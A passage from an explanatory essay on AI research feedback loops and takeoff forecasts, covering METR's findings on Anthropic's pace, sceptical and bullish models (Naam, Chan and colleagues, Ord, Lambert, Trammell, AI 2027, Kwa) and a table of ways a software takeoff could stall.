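The threshold is also uncertain. An *r* of one assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency across the whole development process rises tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. If effort rose tenfold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 32 per cent. The published comparison of a 9 per cent gain with a 15 per cent threshold therefore gives a rough idea of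 the loop's strength, but can't reliably show whether the gain exceeds the threshold.

METR's finding makes the 9 per cent average a less useful guide to the present, but doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Even the 12-fold gain reported informally would only just reach it, and only if the reports were accurate, labour made up all of research effort, and Anthropic's internal models were no better than Opus 4.8. The last condition is certainly false. If labour and compute matter equally, a 12-fold gain in labour raises research effort only about 3.5-fold.

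The recent trend is more favourable to the loop but still falls short of the 15 per cent threshold. Between March and November 2026, the gain that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about fourfold to 12-fold. That threefold rise meets the threshold if the models improved by no more than about seven points in that time, or by fewer than four if labour is only half of research effort. At Claude's earlier pace of about a point a month, they would have improved by around eight points, and METR's estimate implies nearly twice as many. However, the reported gains come from two very different surveys of opinion. Asking the same staff the same question after each new model, and publishing the answers alongside the model's index score, would give a much better estimate.

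### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) put the loop much further below the threshold. Writing in September, before METR's assessment came out, he argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid AI progress, and says he could be wrong.

Estimating the loop from spending can give a gap of that size. Cunningham and colleagues show that *x* equals the share of research spending that goes on inference, multiplied by a measure of how much a better model adds compared with more copies of the same model. Older data put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. If inference takes 10 per cent of research spending, *x* is 1.5 to 3 per cent, which is 5 to 10 times below the threshold. But the share spent on inference can change quickly. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference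 rose 100-fold in six months, so it can't have been above 1 per cent at the start. If inference reached half of all research spending, *x* would be 7.5 to 15 per cent, and most of the gap would be gone.

Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. For Anthropic, METR used data that Naam did not have, and its finding there counts against the broader view that AI progress had not sped up. It doesn't show runaway acceleration, since a year at about twice the old pace could also reflect a one-time increase. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is closer to what Naam would expect.

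His argument that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace has held up better. Cotra, who is far more worried about an intelligence explosion, makes nearly the same point. When progress speeds up, new ideas get harder to find sooner, but the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to hold the new pace. Staff could therefore report that AI helped them more every month while the models improved at a constant rate.

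Naam also expects progress to become harder as resources run short. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A year is a fairly short period, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found that Anthropic had plenty of compute for experiments or that its researchers had learned to manage with less. The difference matters because a company can get past a chip shortage for a year by buying more chips, but the loop sustains itself only if progress would keep accelerating after the company stopped buying more.

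## What the loops imply for takeoff forecasts

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would take months or many years, and much of the disagreement concerns a scenario in which better software alone drives a fast takeoff on chips companies already own.

### The argument for a fast software takeoff

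The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can do every task in AI research.
2. The signals that show which changes are improvements stay sound as research speeds up.
3. The returns to research exceed one, so a growing AI workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas.
4. A fixed stock of chips is enough to test those ideas.
5. Gains in AI research carry over to the wide range of work that the economy values.

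If all five are true, AI keeps improving faster without new hardware and soon surpasses people at nearly everything.

Whether AI can do every research task depends mainly on the automated experiments loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI is on track to do most research tasks within a few years, and possibly all of them. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, expects AI to take over engineering and routine optimisation, but not to replace top researchers soon, because their main skill is making many ideas work together in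 one model. The rise to 26 per cent is compatible with both views, since companies would automate the easiest work first in either case.

Reliable signals matter most in the synthetic data and code search loops, where automatic scores determine which data and code are kept. Chan and colleagues are fairly optimistic about AI research, because agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. Lambert is not optimistic, because he puts more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after pre-training, in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at something else. An agent that optimises one score could do the easy part very well and make the model worse at other things. Takeoff models mostly omit this problem, though Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks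 AI's poor judgement and alignment could become the bottleneck even in coding.

The premise about chips also depends on the automated experiments loop. Eth and Davidson accept the premise with reservations in Forethought's 2025 study of software progress, because they expect researchers to find ways around a shortage. The version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate that counts near-frontier experiments implies the opposite. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data.

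Gains will carry over to other work only if the synthetic data loop can supply training for skills that are hard to score. Tom Davidson expects a more efficient learning method to solve this problem, while Tom Reed expects years of delay. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could be superhuman in cybersecurity and mathematics long before it is generally superhuman.

The probability of the conclusion isn't simply the product of the premises' probabilities, because the premises aren't independent. Five premises at 80 per cent each would give the conclusion a probability of 33 per cent only if they were independent. An AI with excellent research taste, for example, would be able to do more research tasks and would also need fewer chips to do them.

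A fast takeoff also doesn't strictly need every premise, because even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could deliver years of progress quickly. Suppose automation suddenly makes research ten times faster, but *E*, the strength of the loop, is only 0.8, so progress then slows. Efficiency would still rise 1,000-fold in about 16 months, compared with more than six years at the old pace. By then, progress would have slowed to about 2.5 times the old pace.

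### From returns to speed

The premise about returns to research has the most data behind it, though Lambert doubts it too. He cites Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of these returns for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below one.

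They then work out how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. In the Jones model, if the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*A*^(λ − β)

The average estimates are 1.40 for λ, the effect of adding researchers, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

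The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated effort usually keeps the gain below twofold. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. The table lowers λ and β while keeping their ratio at about 1.39.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
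|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months |

So even an exact measurement of the returns to research would leave the speed of a takeoff very uncertain.

In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts from today's pace and ignores the sudden growth of the workforce at full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that workforce from tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 on a task that would take a person a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for uncertainty. Running this workforce would use all of OpenAI's inference compute and leave none for customers.

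The estimates of returns may also be biased. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. They also mostly ignore improvements made after pre-training, and including those would raise the estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on papers, which could distort the result in either direction.

Forethought's study measures software progress in a similar way. Eth and Davidson found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one about every four. They settled on six months for both. These figures leave out software that lets a model do something new, such as the training that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, which they think may matter more than efficiency. Their range of about 0.5 to 2 for the returns on fixed hardware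 supports calling an accelerating loop "plausible" much better than calling it "likely". They conclude that if the loop accelerates, AI could become dramatically more capable within months of full automation.

How far the acceleration goes depends on how much room for improvement remains. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated this room by asking people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the answers. On LessWrong, one author called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

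Uncertainty about how far efficiency can rise affects the size of an explosion much more than its date. With the numbers from Chan and colleagues, efficiency would rise 1,000-fold in about 17.7 months, and progress would then be 15 times as fast as today. If a million-fold rise were possible, reaching it would take only another five weeks, and progress would then be more than 200 times as fast as today. In the model, most of the explosion happens at the very end, where the assumptions are least believable.

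### Which growth equations run to infinity

Toby Ord examines that final stretch in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Most takeoff models assume that the rate of improvement is proportional to some power of *A*. If the power is above one, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is partly a result of the chosen formula. Let *f*(*A*) be the rate of improvement when capability is *A*. The time needed to rise from *A*₀ to infinity is

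∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity

If *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A*₀ is 1, the integral is 1, so *A* becomes infinite after one unit of time. If *f*(*A*) is *A* × log *A*, the integral is infinite, so *A* stays finite at every date, although it grows faster than any exponential. This equation could arise if the number of AI researchers were proportional to *A* and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another.

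This middle case is narrow if improvement is continuous, but it becomes the normal case once each round of improvement takes time. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of the successive rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in the old argument about faster processors, adding a single point to *A* each time is enough. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and *A* stays finite however large each gain is.

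Each generation of AI takes some minimum time to train and test, which limits progress long before growth would become infinite. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, suppose that each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least a month. The minimum takes effect after six doublings. Efficiency then doubles every month, only 4.5 times as fast as today, so progress never becomes ten times as fast. The million-fold rise takes about 29 months instead of 19.

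Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress would first grow at the pace people can sustain, then accelerate as AI shortened each round, then settle into faster exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. That would still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of change each year.

Ord's analysis also weakens the usual test for an explosion, which is whether the elasticity is above one. A measured elasticity applies only to the range in which it was measured, while reaching infinity depends on the whole path. Current measurements can therefore provide evidence for or against an explosion, but they can't confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the path ahead. Ord suggests tracking how the elasticity changes and how short each round can become.

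How fast progress appears to be also depends on the measure. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Some measures can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. METR's time horizon would be infinite if a model completed every task of the kind tested without error. That model might still learn slowly or lack creativity, so a time horizon growing toward infinity wouldn't show that the gains had carried over to other work.

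### Losses in the loop

In March 2026, Lambert described an alternative to an explosion that he called "lossy self-improvement." AI becomes central to its own development, but friction wastes more of the effort as companies add more agents and compute. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. As the chess example shows, that prediction is hard to test unless he specifies a scale for measuring progress.

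The first source of friction is that automatic research covers too little, which is why he has doubts about research tasks and signals. The second is company politics, since someone must decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he considers this minor. The third is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the steps that can't run in parallel limit how much faster the whole job can get.

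Part of this friction comes from human supervision, and would disappear if AI could set the tasks as well as do them. Lambert thinks AI would soon run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which is evidence against the idea that friction already cancels the gains, but a pace that doubled and then held steady would fit his view well.

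Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the Jones model lacks a variable for the limits on using many agents in parallel. The model allows for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still implies that enough of them could make progress at any speed. Trammell thinks this is implausible because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

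He therefore limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools and methods that let them work in parallel. These tools include software for coordinating teams of agents and simulators that let engineers test many factory layouts at the same time. If the tools allow 50,000 AI researchers to work productively, a company that runs a million gets no more done than one that runs 50,000.

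The outcome depends on how fast that ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual forecasts are unaffected. If it rises more slowly, an explosion can still happen, but later. If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the Jones model with returns of 1.39, progress keeps accelerating only if the ceiling rises by more than about 0.72 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency.

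Nobody has measured this number. AI researchers have some clear advantages over people, such as that a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from the switch. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. For now, AI researchers have very similar biases, which could slow their research, just as a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

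### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his coauthors saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, not as their median forecast, and that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication. A forecaster's most likely year can come well before their median if they also think AI might take decades.

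The group later built the AI Futures Model, in which AI first automates coding and superhuman research taste then accelerates progress further. Its forecasts use several milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The dates below come from the scenario, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and a November post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

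| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | scenario: automated coding to superintelligence within 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

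The August forecast relied most on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In a simple version of the forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2, assumes the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and guesses that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as a corrected trend from Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date would be November 2027.

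Two other methods, which extrapolate revenue and METR's time horizon, gave similar dates. The group also began including the time needed to train new models, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The forecasting model still leaves out automated hardware research and any separate shortage of data. To adjust for unknown delays, Halstead gives a 25 per cent chance that the period between automated coding and expert-level AI in every field lasts at least six months, however short the forecasting model predicts it will be.

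In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August they estimated the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the prediction, and AI's contribution to software research was one of the measures furthest behind.

Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic had come out, the same contribution appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues take the report to imply that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that speedup less than a 4 per cent chance. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July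 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

A result this unlikely under the model may mean that progress is fast, but it may equally mean that the model is wrong, in which case the few simulations that match the result are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the source of the error and reached no firm conclusion. Their methods also rely on much of the same evidence, because several use Anthropic's own data or reports from its staff. If the overall pace were 1.3, the low end of what METR considered plausible, AI's 80 per cent share of the increase would bring the pace to only about 1.24, which would remove most of the reason for the revision.

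A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would show that AI can do the research, but not that returns to research exceed one with a fixed supply of chips, or that the gains extend to other kinds of work.

### A slower route to much the same place

Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In the AI Futures Model, changing a single assumption about time horizons could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

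The inputs to Kwa's model are human labour, compute, the difficulty of finding new ideas, and the speed at which better AI automates more tasks. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half of all tasks, each person has twice as much time for each remaining task, and if it does 99 per cent, a hundred times as much.

In Kwa's model, the share of tasks automated rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows. With a mid-range value for the curve's steepness, a 17-fold rise in effective compute takes automation from 50 to 73 per cent. Another 17-fold rise takes it to 88 per cent, and another to 95. If AI did 40 per cent of tasks in January 2026, reaching 99 per cent would require about 1.5 million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year and physical compute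 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, automation would reach 99 per cent in about five and a half years, in mid-2031. His full model, in which compute growth slows after 2029, gives a median date in 2032.

This model assumes that AI never does quite all the research and that extra labour adds little, so software progress can't keep accelerating unless its inputs do. A hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as productive across Kwa's range of assumptions, whereas the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use would make it more than 600 times as productive. This gap, the largest between the forecasts, reflects a disagreement about whether labour can replace chips.

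Kwa still expects research output to be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, because compute keeps growing while AI takes over more of the work. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. So a forecaster can reject the software-only argument and still expect fast progress.

The model leaves out superhuman research taste and any effect of AI on the wider economy, and its forecast may already be too slow. Anthropic's staff informally reported in November 2026 that they were 12 times as productive, which in Kwa's equations corresponds to AI doing 92 per cent of the tasks. The rough calculation above doesn't reach that level until early 2029. If the true gain was fourfold, AI would be doing 75 per cent, which the calculation reaches in autumn 2027. Either figure would put Anthropic ahead of the calculation,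 though the model describes AI development in general and staff tend to overestimate such gains.

### What forecasters say when asked

Some forecasts come from people's judgement instead of a model. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. METR estimates that Anthropic is already halfway from the old pace to three times that pace, so both groups might well give higher figures today.

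Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a co-author of Chan's, has given a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different question from the pilot study, which looks far less confident. An AI could build its successor without people and still take as long as they did. Clark sees evidence that outsiders can't, but he also works for a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

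None of these figures is the probability of a software intelligence explosion, and neither is the 49 per cent from Tadepalli's simulations.

### What could fail first

Even if the software loop stalls, the hardware loops could still accelerate. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects a hardware-driven takeoff to start more gradually than a software-driven one but eventually become very fast. It would also spread power across more countries and industries, whereas a software explosion would probably concentrate it in one company or country.

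The table lists the main ways a software takeoff could go. Several could happen together, and the early signs are easiest to see from inside an AI company.

| What fails first | Shape of the takeoff | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do some research tasks | a jump in pace, then a rate that people set | staff spend nearly all their time on a few kinds of task, and new models free up none of it |
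| Signals stop tracking real improvement | scores accelerate while real progress slows | changes that win small tests disappoint in large training runs |
| Returns to research fall below one | a burst that fades | AI adds more to research each year, but models improve more slowly |
| Compute for experiments runs short | progress follows the supply of chips | extra agents add little, while extra chips add a lot |
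| Agents can't work together in large numbers | one large speedup, then growth as coordination improves | extra agents repeat old ideas even when chips are free |
| Gains don't carry over to other work | a fast takeoff in coding, mathematics and AI research only | scores on easily checked work pull away from the rest |
| Training and testing reach a minimum time | fast but steady exponential growth | the time between generations stops falling, and each brings a similar gain |
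| Nothing, until physical limits | acceleration over many generations, then a plateau | generations get shorter and gains get larger with the same staff and chips |
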